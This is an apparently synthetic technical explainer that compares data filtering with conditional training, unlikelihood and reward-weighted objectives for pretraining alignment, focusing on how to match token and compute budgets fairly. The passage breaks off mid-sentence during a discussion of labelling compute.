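# Matching compute and data budgets when comparing data filtering with other pretraining alignment objectives

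## Why filtering makes a fair comparison difficult

Data filtering means deleting unwanted documents before a large language model trains on them. Developers filter to remove spam, duplicates and text in the wrong language. They can also filter for alignment, which means bringing a model's output closer to what people want from it. A language model learns to imitate its training text, including insults and leaked phone numbers, so one way to prevent this is to remove such text.

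Other remedies leave the text in and change the training objective, the quantity that training maximizes. Conditional training labels each passage as good or bad, and a user later asks for the good kind. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the bad passages. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares filtering with these two objectives and two others, using small models.

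Filtering leaves less text to train on, and the amount of text has a large effect on how good a model gets. A model trained on filtered data will therefore also differ from one trained with another method in how much text it was trained on, how often that text was repeated, or how much compute the training used. Any of these differences may explain a gap between their scores.

### What happens in pretraining

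In pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a web corpus of 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. The paper's vocabulary had 50,257 different tokens. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. Giving all 50,257 tokens equal probability would produce a loss of about 10.8, and training lowers it.

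Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions. Korbak and colleagues' models had 124 million parameters; large models have many billions. In each training step, the computer processes a batch of text, measures the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A standard batch for Kaplan and colleagues held 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly half a million tokens, and a standard run lasted 250,000 steps. The run therefore processed 131 billion tokens from a corpus of fewer than 23 billion, making nearly six full passes, or epochs, through the text.

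A filter also needs a way to judge text, usually a classifier, which is a separate model that scores each passage. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, which estimates the probability that a passage is rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. Its developers had trained it mostly on short online comments, so Korbak and colleagues split their documents into sentences and scored each one. Their filter then averaged the scores within each document and dropped every document whose average was above a threshold. They set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the documents, so they decided how much text to remove. Dropping a whole document also removes its harmless sentences, and averaging can let a vile sentence stay in the data when it appears in a long, mostly polite document.

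### Pool, unique tokens, tokens seen, compute

Four quantities describe how much text and work go into a run, and people often run them together under the word "data" or "budget".

The pool is all the text available before filtering. Unique tokens are the distinct tokens a model trains on, each counted once even if training repeats it. Tokens seen are all the tokens processed in training, including repeats, so the number of epochs is tokens seen divided by unique tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training.

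A rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues ties compute to the rest:

C ≈ 6ND

In the estimate 6ND, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens seen. Predicting one token uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, another 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token. The estimate leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, and a part of the work that grows with the length of the passage. For most models, both are small enough to ignore. For 124 million parameters and the 3.32 billion tokens that Korbak and colleagues used, the estimate is about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

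D in this formula counts tokens seen, and a repeated token takes as much compute to process as a new one. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) splits D into U unique tokens times R epochs, so that C = 6NRU. Six passes over one billion unique tokens take the same compute as one pass over six billion, so runs with equal compute can differ in how much unique text they use.

Whether a filter causes a shortage of text depends on how large the pool is relative to the training budget. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition in choosing training text, in which every entrant trains the same model in the same way. At the smallest scale, a model with 412 million parameters trains on 8.2 billion tokens, which takes 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 26 hours on one H100 processor. The pool at that scale is 469 billion tokens, so an entrant can discard 98%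 of it and still have enough fresh text for a full run. Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, had a pool of 3.32 billion tokens and a training budget of the same size, so anything the filter deleted left too little fresh text for a full run.

### A pool of one hundred documents

Suppose the pool holds 100 documents of equal length and a filter deletes 40. Conditional training can use all 100 once. The filtered run has only 60, so it must stop early, repeat some documents, or add new ones.

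| Run | Pool | Unique documents | Documents seen | Epochs | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, one pass | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| Filter, then stop early | 100 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 60% |
| Filter, then repeat | 100 | 60 | 100 | 1.67 | 100% |
| Filter, then fetch more | 167 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100% |

Stopping early gives the filtered model 40% less training. If it then turns out worse at language, nobody can tell whether the cause is the deleted documents or the shorter training. Comparing it with the unfiltered model after 60 documents isn't entirely fair either, because researchers usually lower the learning rate during a run, on a schedule fixed in advance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that models end up best when this schedule matches the length of the run. A model inspected partway through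 a long schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends there. A proper control would be a second unfiltered run, planned for 60 documents from the start.

Korbak and colleagues discarded the low-scoring documents and trained on the rest for several epochs until they had used up the token budget. This matches the other run's compute and tokens seen, but the filtered model sees less varied text. It trains on 40 of its documents twice, while the other model uses the same compute on the 40 documents that the filter removed. The repetition in this example is mild, but common filters often remove much more than 40% of the data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five standard filters for general text quality to a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. To see as many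 tokens as one pass over the whole sample provides, a model would need two epochs on the loosest of these filtered sets and about 48 on the strictest.

Fetching new text looks like the cleanest option in the table, since only the pool differs. The filter keeps 60 of every 100 documents, so a full run of 100 needs a pool of about 167, and someone has to find and score the additional 67. This matters little when text is plentiful, but when text is scarce it gives the filtered run an unfair advantage, because the competing run could have trained on those 67 documents too. Scarcity is no longer unusual. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that good text now limits training more than compute does.

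More careful experiments will not remove the conflict, because two methods cannot train on the same number of unique tokens when one uses the whole pool and the other deletes part of it. Deleting 40 documents at random from the unfiltered side would even out the counts, and this would be a sensible control for some purposes. But it would also remove the supposed advantage of conditional training, which is that it does not need to discard any data.

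### Why studies fix a token budget at all

Training every model until it stops improving and then comparing the results takes a lot of compute, and it leaves open how large the models should be. In most studies, researchers instead choose a model size and a number of tokens in advance, usually guided by the work of Hoffmann and colleagues.

They asked how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. Since C ≈ 6ND, a larger model must make do with fewer tokens. They trained over 400 models, and at each of nine compute budgets they varied the size and found a valley in the loss: models to one side were too small, and models to the other had too little training. They also fitted a formula,

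L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because language is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the cost of a model that is too small, and the term with D is the cost of too little text. A, B, α and β are constants that they estimated from the runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 400 million parameters should be trained on 8.0 billion tokens, and a model with one billion on 20.2 billion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On nearly every task they tried, it outperformed Gopher, which had used about the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Training at this ratio is called "compute-optimal".

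The ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter has held up reasonably well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, refitted the formula under three readings of them, and got about 20 each time. Chai and Xiong find an optimum nearer 25 in their setup, and some variation between datasets is to be expected. Developers of commercial and open models routinely train on far more tokens than the ratio recommends. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts OLMo-7B at 17.5 times the recommended number and Llama 3 70B at over 10 times. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this because the ratio minimises loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards,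 which is lower for a small model trained for longer.

The ratio of tokens to parameters is a convenient starting point for an experiment, though. DataComp-LM sets its budgets at 20 tokens per parameter, or a multiple of that. Korbak and colleagues chose 3.32 billion tokens for a 124-million-parameter model, about 27 per parameter, because they took that to be compute-optimal.

Every run that Hoffmann and colleagues used trained for less than one epoch, so the number of tokens seen equaled the number of unique tokens. The two numbers differ once a filter forces repetition. For example, a filter that removed 40% of a 3.32-billion-token pool would leave 16 unique tokens per parameter, while the model would still see 27 tokens per parameter in total. Lovelace and colleagues point out that the formula holds only where every token is new, so it cannot be used to determine whether such a run is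 still compute-optimal.

### What a comparison may be asking

Which quantity to hold equal depends on what the experimenter wants to know, and there are at least three reasonable things to want.

A developer working in a small language may have a fixed supply of text and want the method that makes the most of it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, mention that filtering one large web corpus for Basque or Slovenian leaves something like 100 million tokens. In this situation, every method should start from the same pool and take as many passes over it as improve its results. Mohri and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered text in this way and found that the ranking depended on the compute budget. The unfiltered sample gave the worst loss of all when compute was low, but the best when there was enough. This is a strong reason to distrust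 a ranking from a single budget. However, they measured how well the models predicted text and did not measure toxicity, so the result does not show which method makes a model better behaved.

A developer with plenty of text but a limited compute budget has a different problem, which is to train the best model within that budget. It would be odd for this developer to repeat 60 documents when thousands more are available. The filtered run should therefore use fresh text, and the budget should include the compute used to score it.

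A researcher may instead want to compare methods after the same amount of training, using the same model, number of steps and number of tokens seen. Of the three designs, this is the closest to what Korbak and colleagues did. It isolates the objective better than the other two when the pool is large. When the pool is no larger than the token budget, the filtered model has to repeat data to reach that budget, so its score reflects both the filter and the repetition.

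## How each objective uses undesirable text

Suppose the pool contains this review: "The bakery on the corner opens at seven. The man behind the counter is a worthless idiot. The rye bread is very good." Say a toxicity classifier gives the first and third sentences a 0.0005 probability of being toxic, and the second 0.9. Every objective that Korbak and colleagues compared starts from scores like these, but the objectives differ in what training then does with the insult and the two sentences around it.

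The formulas use the scores as a reward, R, which is higher for better text. For toxicity, R is the negative of the classifier's probability, so the three sentences have rewards of −0.0005, −0.9 and −0.0005. For personal information, R is minus the number of names, phone numbers and similar items that a detector finds per character. For Python code, it is minus the number of style violations per character. A "segment" is a sentence of text or a line of code.

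### Ordinary training and filtering

Ordinary pretraining, or maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), ignores the reward. It looks for the parameters that maximise

L_MLE(x) = log π(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ log pᵢⱼ

Here x is a document, π is the model, and π(x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole document. The index i counts segments, and j counts tokens within a segment. pᵢⱼ is the probability the model assigns to the actual token at position j of segment i, given all earlier text in the document. The loss is the negative of this sum, so maximising the sum minimises the loss.

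The network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. If the actual next token has probability p, MLE pushes its logit up in proportion to 1 − p and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. If the model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.02 after "is a worthless", the upward push is 0.98, close to the maximum. A word with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1. MLE trains on all three sentences of the review this way, so the model becomes more likely to write the insult. MLE adds nothing to the text and needs no special step at generation.

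Filtering uses the same formula for some documents and nothing for the others:

L_Filt(x) = log π(x) if avg R(x) > t, and 0 otherwise

avg R(x) is the mean reward of the document's segments and t is the threshold. In the toxicity experiments, the threshold corresponded to an average toxicity score of 0.00078. The review averages 0.30, so the filter drops it. In the formula a dropped document contributes zero and therefore no gradient. In practice the model never meets it at all, even as context. Generation works as it does after MLE.

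The filter deletes the two harmless sentences along with the insult. Averaging can keep a longer document below this threshold, but only if it is very long. If all its other sentences score 0.0005, a document needs about 3,200 sentences to offset one that scores 0.9. The documents in the toxicity pool had about 1,700 tokens on average, or perhaps 70 sentences. If 1% of all sentences were such insults, scattered at random over documents of 70 sentences, about half of the documents would contain at least one, and the filter would delete about half the pool to remove 1% of its sentences. Real insults cluster in certain documents, so the true loss is smaller, but the filter still deletes the harmless sentences around them.

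Data losses can grow quickly as filtering gets stricter. In an earlier experiment, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used another classifier to filter the documents of C4, a large web corpus, at three toxicity thresholds. The loosest kept 85% of the documents, the middle one 57% and the strictest 22%.

An advantage of deleting whole documents is that it may remove undesirable sentences that look acceptable in isolation. A classifier that sees one sentence at a time will miss hostility that is only apparent from the surrounding conversation, and a document with one obvious insult probably contains more of this subtle hostility.

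### Conditional training

Conditional training keeps the whole review and puts a label, called a control token, in front of each segment:

L_Cond(x) = log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

xᵢ is the i-th of the document's n segments and cᵢ is its control token, which is "good" if R(xᵢ) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise. The two labels are new entries in the vocabulary. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues set the threshold at a score of 0.00056, so the review becomes "good", the opening hours, "bad", the insult, "good", the bread. The model reads all of it, and every token gets the same upward push as under MLE, the labels included. The text grows by one token per segment. With sentences of 25 tokens, labels would make up about 4% of the tokens that the model processes.

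It may seem odd that an objective meant to prevent insults pushes their probability up. What differs from MLE is the context in which it does so. MLE raises the probability of "worthless idiot" after "The man behind the counter is a". Conditional training raises it after the same words with "bad" in front of them. The formula splits into two parts for each segment:

log π(cᵢ | earlier text) + log π(xᵢ | cᵢ, earlier text)

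The first part of the conditional objective trains the model to predict whether the next sentence will be acceptable, and the second trains it to write that sentence given the label. Suppose 5% of the sentences that follow some context are insults. A perfectly trained MLE model would write an insult there 5% of the time. A perfectly trained conditional model would give the label "bad" a probability of 5%. If the user supplied the label "good", the only insults left would be those that the classifier had wrongly labelled "good".

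A model can learn from a passage this way without imitating it, because the same parameters produce the predictions after both labels. When the model writes after "good", it can use what it learned from the insult, such as spelling, grammar, and where people stand in a bakery. The drawback of sharing parameters is that nothing in the formula keeps the two kinds of text strictly apart. The model separates them only as far as doing so improves its predictions, and a small or briefly trained model may do it imperfectly.

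A related experiment suggests that labels need not come from a toxicity classifier to have this effect. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained models on text labeled with its source, then generated samples using Wikipedia's web address as a prefix. The samples were significantly less toxic than an ordinary model's. Adding the prefix also made the ordinary model's samples less toxic, but by a smaller amount. A model evidently learns something about which kinds of text go together even when trained without source labels, and consistent labels strengthen that association.

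Conditional training requires extra steps at generation. Korbak and colleagues began each sample with the usual start-of-document marker, then "good", then the prompt if there was one. But the labels are ordinary tokens that the model has learned to predict, so it could produce "bad" after any sentence and continue with undesirable text. For toxicity and personal information, the researchers therefore set the probability of both labels to zero during sampling. For code, they blocked only "bad", let the model write "good" before each new line, and deleted these labels afterwards.

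They also left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled during training. This slightly improved the model's general ability, which they measured by how closely its predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model, and it reduced alignment only negligibly. They conjecture that because text written by GPT-3 has no labels, a model trained with a label before every sentence predicts it poorly. The unlabelled sentences may also help with sampling, because blocking both labels leaves every sentence after the first without one, and the model would otherwise have had no training on such text.

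Control tokens predate their use for alignment. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model with a code at the start of each sequence, based mostly on the text's source, such as Wikipedia or Amazon reviews. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a horror story after one code and a product review after another. It was trained to predict the text given the code, but not to predict the code itself. Korbak and colleagues labeled each segment instead of only the start of the text, and found that this worked substantially better. They also mention that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

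A more recent variant uses the model's predictions of the label as a warning signal. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts copies of a marker, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, at random positions in unsafe passages and never in safe text. During generation, a search procedure steers away from continuations in which the marker is likely to come next.

### Unlikelihood

Unlikelihood training also keeps the whole review but reverses the direction of training on the insult:

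L_UL(x) = Σ log pᵢⱼ over segments with R(xᵢ) > t, plus α · Σ log(1 − pᵢⱼ) over segments with R(xᵢ) ≤ t

Each sum runs over all the tokens in its segments. The first is ordinary MLE. In the second, 1 − pᵢⱼ is the total probability of every token other than the one that appears at that position, so raising it lowers the probability of the token that appears. α weights the second sum and is unrelated to the exponent α in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues used α = 1 for toxicity and personal information and 0.01 for code. The method adds no tokens, and generation needs no special step.

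The insult is still in the model's context when it predicts the sentence about the bread. The model therefore gets some training in continuing politely after rude text, which a model trained on filtered data gets only from rude text the filter missed.

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) derives the gradient, which shows why unlikelihood training can harm fluency. For a penalised token with probability p, the push on its logit is −α·p, so it is strongest for tokens the model considers likely and nearly vanishes for improbable ones. Suppose that in the review the model gives "counter" a probability of 0.6 after "The man behind the", and "idiot" 0.02 after "is a worthless". With α = 1, unlikelihood pushes "counter" down thirty times as hard as "idiot". Most of the words in an offensive sentence are ordinary, and the predictable ones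 among them are penalised most.

Of course, ordinary words also occur in acceptable sentences, where the first sum pushes them up again. The two forces settle at a compromise. Take a context in which only one next word is possible, and let g be the share of its occurrences that fall in acceptable segments and b the share in bad ones. The objective there is g·log p + α·b·log(1 − p), which is greatest at

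p = g / (g + α·b)

With 5% of the occurrences in bad segments and α = 1, the best value of p is 0.95, even if the word always comes next in that context. The model therefore learns to write something else one time in twenty. Sampling methods that discard the least probable tokens can hide an error of this size. They help little when the earlier words already make a sentence clearly offensive, because g is then close to zero, and so is the best probability for the actual next word, even if that word is "the". MLE and conditional training always show the model a correct continuation, whereas unlikelihood training on a bad segment only lowers the probability of the actual token, and the other tokens gain that probability in proportion to what they already had.

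This calculation makes the idealised assumption that the model can fit each context separately, but the experimental results are consistent with it. Korbak and colleagues found slightly more repetition in the samples, and very low accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage after training against toxicity. Accuracy matched MLE's after training against personal information, so the damage depends on what the method penalises.

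Welleck and colleagues invented unlikelihood training to stop models from repeating themselves. When their MLE model always chose the most probable word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, against 0.6% in human text. Their basic version of the method penalised words that had already appeared in the context, but never the correct next word. It also kept the ordinary MLE term at every position, so training always raised the probability of the correct word. Duplicates fell to 28%, with only a small loss in how well the model predicted text. In the adaptation by Korbak and colleagues, the penalised token is the one that actually comes next, and bad segments have no MLE term to balance the penalty.

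### Weighting segments by their reward

The remaining two objectives come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Neither ever pushes a token down for being in a bad segment. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) trains on everything but gives bad segments less weight:

L_RWR(x) = Σᵢ exp(R(xᵢ)/β) · Σⱼ log pᵢⱼ

β controls how quickly the weight falls as the reward gets worse. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used β = 1. The two acceptable sentences in the review then have a weight of almost exactly 1, and the insult has exp(−0.9), or 0.41. The model still learns to write the insult, at a bit under half strength. Even a sentence that the classifier was certain about would keep a weight of 0.37.

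With β = 10, the setting used for personal information, the weighting has almost no effect. One phone number in a sentence of 60 characters gives a reward of about −0.017 and a weight of 0.998, so it is unsurprising that RWR improved on MLE's alignment only slightly. A much smaller β would make RWR behave very differently. At β = 0.1, the insult would have a weight of about 0.0001, so it would stay in the context but contribute almost nothing as a prediction target.

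Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) replaces the reward in the weight with the advantage, which is the difference between the reward and what the model expected:

L_AWR(x) = α · Σᵢ Σⱼ exp((R(xᵢ) − Vᵢⱼ)/β) · log pᵢⱼ − (1 − α) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (Vᵢⱼ − R(xᵢ))²

Vᵢⱼ is an estimate of the segment's reward at token j. A small output layer added to the language model produces this estimate, and the second sum trains that layer and the network beneath it to estimate rewards accurately. α sets the balance between predicting text and estimating rewards, and β works as in RWR.

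In the review, the estimate might be −0.01 early in the second sentence. With β = 1, the words there get a weight of exp(−0.89), or 0.41. By the end of the sentence, the estimate may have fallen to −0.7, which raises the weight to exp(−0.2), or 0.82. The closing words of an insult can therefore get more weight than its harmless opening, because the estimate is by then closer to the low reward. If the estimate is still low when a harmless remark about bread follows, that remark gets a weight above 1. As with RWR, the weights are always positive, so the model still learns to write every sentence in its training data. Neither method adds tokens to the text or changes how the model generates.

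### Documents against segments

The six treatments of the review look like this:

| Objective | Acceptable sentences | Insult | Added to the text | At generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | Pushed up | Pushed up | Nothing | Nothing special |
| Filtering | Absent | Absent | Nothing | Nothing special |
| Conditional training | Pushed up after "good" | Pushed up after "bad" | One label per segment | Start with "good", block labels |
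| Unlikelihood | Pushed up | Pushed down | Nothing | Nothing special |
| RWR | Pushed up, weight 1.00 | Pushed up, weight 0.41 | Nothing | Nothing special |
| AWR | Pushed up, weight varies | Pushed up, weight varies | Nothing | Nothing special |

Filtering makes one decision for the whole document, while the methods that use labels, penalties or weights treat each segment separately, so their thresholds are hard to compare. In the toxicity experiments, filtering and unlikelihood had the same threshold, a score of 0.00078, but did not treat the same text as bad. If a document has nine sentences scoring 0.0005 and one scoring 0.003, its average is 0.00075, so the filter keeps it and the model learns to write all ten sentences. Unlikelihood, at the same threshold, trains the model to make the tenth sentence less likely. In the bakery review, by contrast, filtering removes two sentences that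 unlikelihood trains on normally. The filter's average also counts every sentence equally regardless of length, so a rude two-word sentence can outweigh a long, useful paragraph.

Korbak and colleagues tried several settings for each objective and kept the one with the best combination of alignment and general ability. This is a reasonable way to find out how well each method can do. However, they did not try to make the methods mark the same text, so the share of text a filter deletes can't be used as the share that conditional training labels "bad", or vice versa.

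In a footnote that the 2023 paper lacks, Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), concedes that there is "an unfortunate mismatch" because filtering applies its threshold to documents while conditional training applies it at a finer level. Korbak says he did not filter within documents because the model would then have needed further changes before it could generate whole documents. Cutting the insult out of the review would leave a text that jumps from the opening hours to the bread, and a model trained on many such texts might learn to make similar jumps.

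The mismatch matters because conditional training worked much better with a label on each segment than with one on the whole document, while filtering was applied only to whole documents. When conditional training beats filtering in these experiments, part of its lead may therefore come from making decisions sentence by sentence rather than from keeping the bad text. Loss masking would be a fairer baseline because it keeps bad segments as context, so the document stays readable, but doesn't train the model to predict them.

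## Five ways to match the budgets

Whichever baseline researchers choose, they still have to decide how much text and compute each method gets. Five designs cover most of the possibilities:

- Design A, stopping early: the filtered model trains once on the kept text and stops. This measures what filtering costs when nobody makes up for the deleted text.
- Design B, repetition: the filtered model goes through the kept text again until it has seen as many tokens as its rivals. This suits a developer who has one pool and one training budget and wants the best method for them.
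- Design C, a larger pool: researchers fetch and filter more text until the kept part fills the budget with fresh tokens. This suits a developer with plenty of text.
- Design D, random deletion: researchers add a control run that loses the same share of text at random and repeats the rest equally often. This separates the effect of what a filter deletes from the effect of having less text.
- Design E, matching by outcome: researchers take the filtered model's result and work out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach it.

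The table below applies the five methods to a model with 124 million parameters, a budget of 3.32 billion tokens and a filter that keeps half of the pool's tokens. The classifier also has 124 million parameters, like the one Korbak and colleagues used for toxicity. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

| Run | Pool | Unique tokens | Tokens seen | Epochs | Training compute | Labelling compute |
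|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.32B | 3.32B | 3.32B | 1 | 2.47 | 0 |
| Conditional training | 3.32B | 3.32B | 3.45B with labels | 1 | 2.57 | 0.82 |
| A: filter, stop early | 3.32B | 1.66B | 1.66B | 1 | 1.24 | 0.82 |
| B: filter, repeat | 3.32B | 1.66B | 3.32B | 2 | 2.47 | 0.82 |
| C: filter a larger pool | 6.64B | 3.32B | 3.32B | 1 | 2.47 | 1.65 |
| D: random control for B | 3.32B | 1.66B | 3.32B | 2 | 2.47 | 0 |
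| E: unfiltered runs to match | As needed | Varies | Varies | Varies | Read off a curve | 0 |

The keep fraction of one half is an assumption that simplifies the arithmetic. Korbak and colleagues set their thresholds at percentiles of documents, and half of the documents may not contain half of the tokens. *DETER* (2026) compares filtering with a way of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. Its filter deletes the highest-scoring documents until they contain 20% of the corpus's tokens, which makes it much easier to tell how much text a filtered run has lost.

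### Stopping early or repeating the kept text

Stopping early gives the filtered model half as much training compute as the other models, but its total compute falls by only 17% because the classifier still has to process the whole pool. In Korbak and colleagues' runs, the filtered model's misalignment score, which is the automatic scorer's average score for undesirable content in a model's samples, kept falling as training went on. A filtered run half as long would probably have ended with a worse score, and design A would then have understated what filtering can do.

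Design A makes sense if the developer cannot run a second pass. Otherwise, the developer has little reason to leave half of the training budget unused.

Korbak and colleagues used design B, in which the number of epochs is one divided by the fraction of text the filter keeps. A filter that keeps half of the text leads to two epochs, and one that keeps a tenth leads to ten. A model usually learns less from a repeated token than from a new one, and design B includes this disadvantage in the measured effect of filtering. That is right for a developer who has no other text, because filtering would force them to repeat what remains. For a developer who could easily get more text, it makes filtering look worse than it would be in practice.

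The best strictness for a filter also depends on how long training will last. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) defines data selection as choosing which examples to use, and how many, to minimise validation loss after exactly C training steps, each a forward and backward pass. A small set of excellent examples may be the best choice when C is small, but a long run would repeat that set many times. A benchmark that follows design B at a single budget can therefore show which threshold is best only for that budget.

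### Fetching more text

When the filter keeps half of the text, design C needs a pool of 6.64 billion tokens, and the classifier must process all of it. Training takes the same compute as before, but labelling doubles to 1.65 × 10¹⁸ operations. The total is about 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, two thirds more than ordinary training.

The unfiltered model needs only 3.32 billion tokens, which researchers can draw at random from the larger pool. Both models then train on the same number of tokens, with no repeats, and the only planned difference is which tokens those are. When text is plentiful, the ordinary baseline therefore also serves as a control for deleting text at random.

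*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, although its filter selects for quality. Each selection rule, including random choice, picked 126 million rows of text (20%) from a source of 630 million. The researchers then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters from scratch on 70 billion tokens. The paper's main filter beat random choice by 4.13 percentage points on a group of benchmarks. Text that overlapped with the test questions might have explained this lead, so the researchers removed the overlapping rows, repeated the selection and trained new models. The lead shrank to 3.40 points. Both comparisons used equal numbers of selected rows and training tokens, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the remaining lead.

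### Random deletion as a control

Design D is the one that isolates the effect of content when the pool is too small to fill the budget. The control run deletes as many tokens as the filter does, but picks the documents at random, and it then repeats what is left for the same number of epochs. Let S be a model's misalignment score. The total effect of filtering splits into two parts:

S_filtered − S_full = (S_filtered − S_random) + (S_random − S_full)

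The first bracket is the effect of deleting these documents instead of random ones. The second is the effect of having less text and repeating it. Suppose the model trained on the full pool scores 0.010, the random control 0.012 and the filtered model 0.004. The filter lowered the score by 0.006 overall. Its choice of documents lowered the score by 0.008, and having less text and repeating it raised the score by 0.002.

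Korbak and colleagues did not train such a control. It would have required no labelling and one more run per task of 2.47 × 10¹⁸ operations, about as many as any other run in their benchmark.

Even this control doesn't isolate the effect of toxicity. The toxicity pool came from the Pile, a collection of text from many kinds of sources, and a toxicity filter will delete far more from some sources than from others. The filtered data will therefore also differ from the control data in genre, dialect and document length. A stricter control would randomly delete as many tokens from each source as the filter does.

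One control run may also be too few, judging by an experiment in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026). It concerns fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, and uses a set of 1,000 conversations. The filter under test removed 244 of them. An earlier control had removed 500 at random, and the paper acknowledges that this could not separate the effect of which rows were missing from the effect of how many. The researchers therefore ran a second control that removed exactly 244 at random. They measured how much misalignment fine-tuning had added, using multiple-choice questions about 15 kinds of misbehaviour. With all 1,000 conversations, the added misalignment was small, between 0.013 and 0.021 on the three models below. Removing rows changed it by these percentages:

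| Model | Change with the filter | Change with random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −55% | +99% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | −20% | +32% |
| GPT-4.1 | −9% | −43% |

The filter beat random deletion on the first two models in the table but did worse than random deletion on GPT-4.1. *Alignment Forecasting* offers no tested explanation for the reversal. A fourth model showed too little misalignment under any treatment to allow a comparison.

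On all three models, deleting a random quarter of the rows changed the score more than the filter did, raising it on two and lowering it on one. Because the direction varied, much of the change is probably due to chance, either in which rows were deleted or in the training run itself. Fine-tuning on a thousand rows is surely noisier than pretraining on billions of tokens, but a study that follows design D should still repeat the random deletion several times and report the spread.

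### Matching by outcome

Design E fixes a result and compares the compute needed to reach it, whereas the other designs fix the inputs and compare the results. Rathi and Radford (2026) used it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to measure how well filtering removes medical knowledge. They trained models of several sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on unfiltered data and plotted each model's loss on medical text against its training compute, on logarithmic axes. They then interpolated linearly between neighbouring points on this plot to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to match a filtered model's loss.

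For example, suppose unfiltered models reach a medical loss of 3.6 with 10¹⁸ operations and 3.0 with 10¹⁹, and a filtered model trained with 10¹⁹ has a loss of 3.3. On the logarithmic plot, 3.3 lies a little less than halfway from 3.6 to 3.0, so an unfiltered model would reach it with about 3.0 × 10¹⁸ operations. The filtered model therefore needed 3.3 times as much compute to reach the same medical loss. In practice, this factor can be in the thousands.

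This design gives a difference in loss a practical meaning. Few people know whether a gap of 0.3 is large, but most can understand that training wasted 70% of the compute. However, the design needs a series of baselines instead of one, and its results are only as reliable as the curve through them.

The method is harder to apply to toxicity. An unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls steadily with more training, so it nearly always matches the filtered model's loss at some amount of compute. Misalignment scores may not fall this way. As an unfiltered model gets better at imitating its training text, it should produce insults about as often as that text does. If the filtered model's score is lower than that, no amount of compute will bring the unfiltered model down to it, so there is no compute ratio to report.

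Researchers can match models on general ability and then compare alignment. *DETER* compares three methods that remove knowledge from a finished model, using settings that left all of them with the same general loss, to see how well they resist attempts to restore the knowledge. With general loss held equal, a method can't do better merely by damaging the model more.

Mohri and colleagues apply a related idea to whole datasets. They trained models of different sizes for different numbers of steps on each dataset, giving every run its own learning-rate schedule, and kept the best loss at each level of compute. This compares each dataset at the model size and training length that suit it, whereas a single arbitrary size could favour one dataset.

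### What labelling costs

Designs B and C match training compute, but neither counts the classifier. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, do count it. Their method puts a judge model's verdict on a document's quality in front of the document, much like a control token, and they compare it with ordinary training at equal total compute:

total compute = 6·N·T + 2·N_ann·T_ann

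The first term is the familiar 6ND, with T for the tokens seen. N_ann is the number of parameters of the model that does the labelling, and T_ann is the number of tokens that it processes. The factor is 2 instead of 6 because labelling needs only the forward pass, in which the model reads the text. For ordinary training the second term is zero. Dividing it by the first gives the cost of labelling relative to training:

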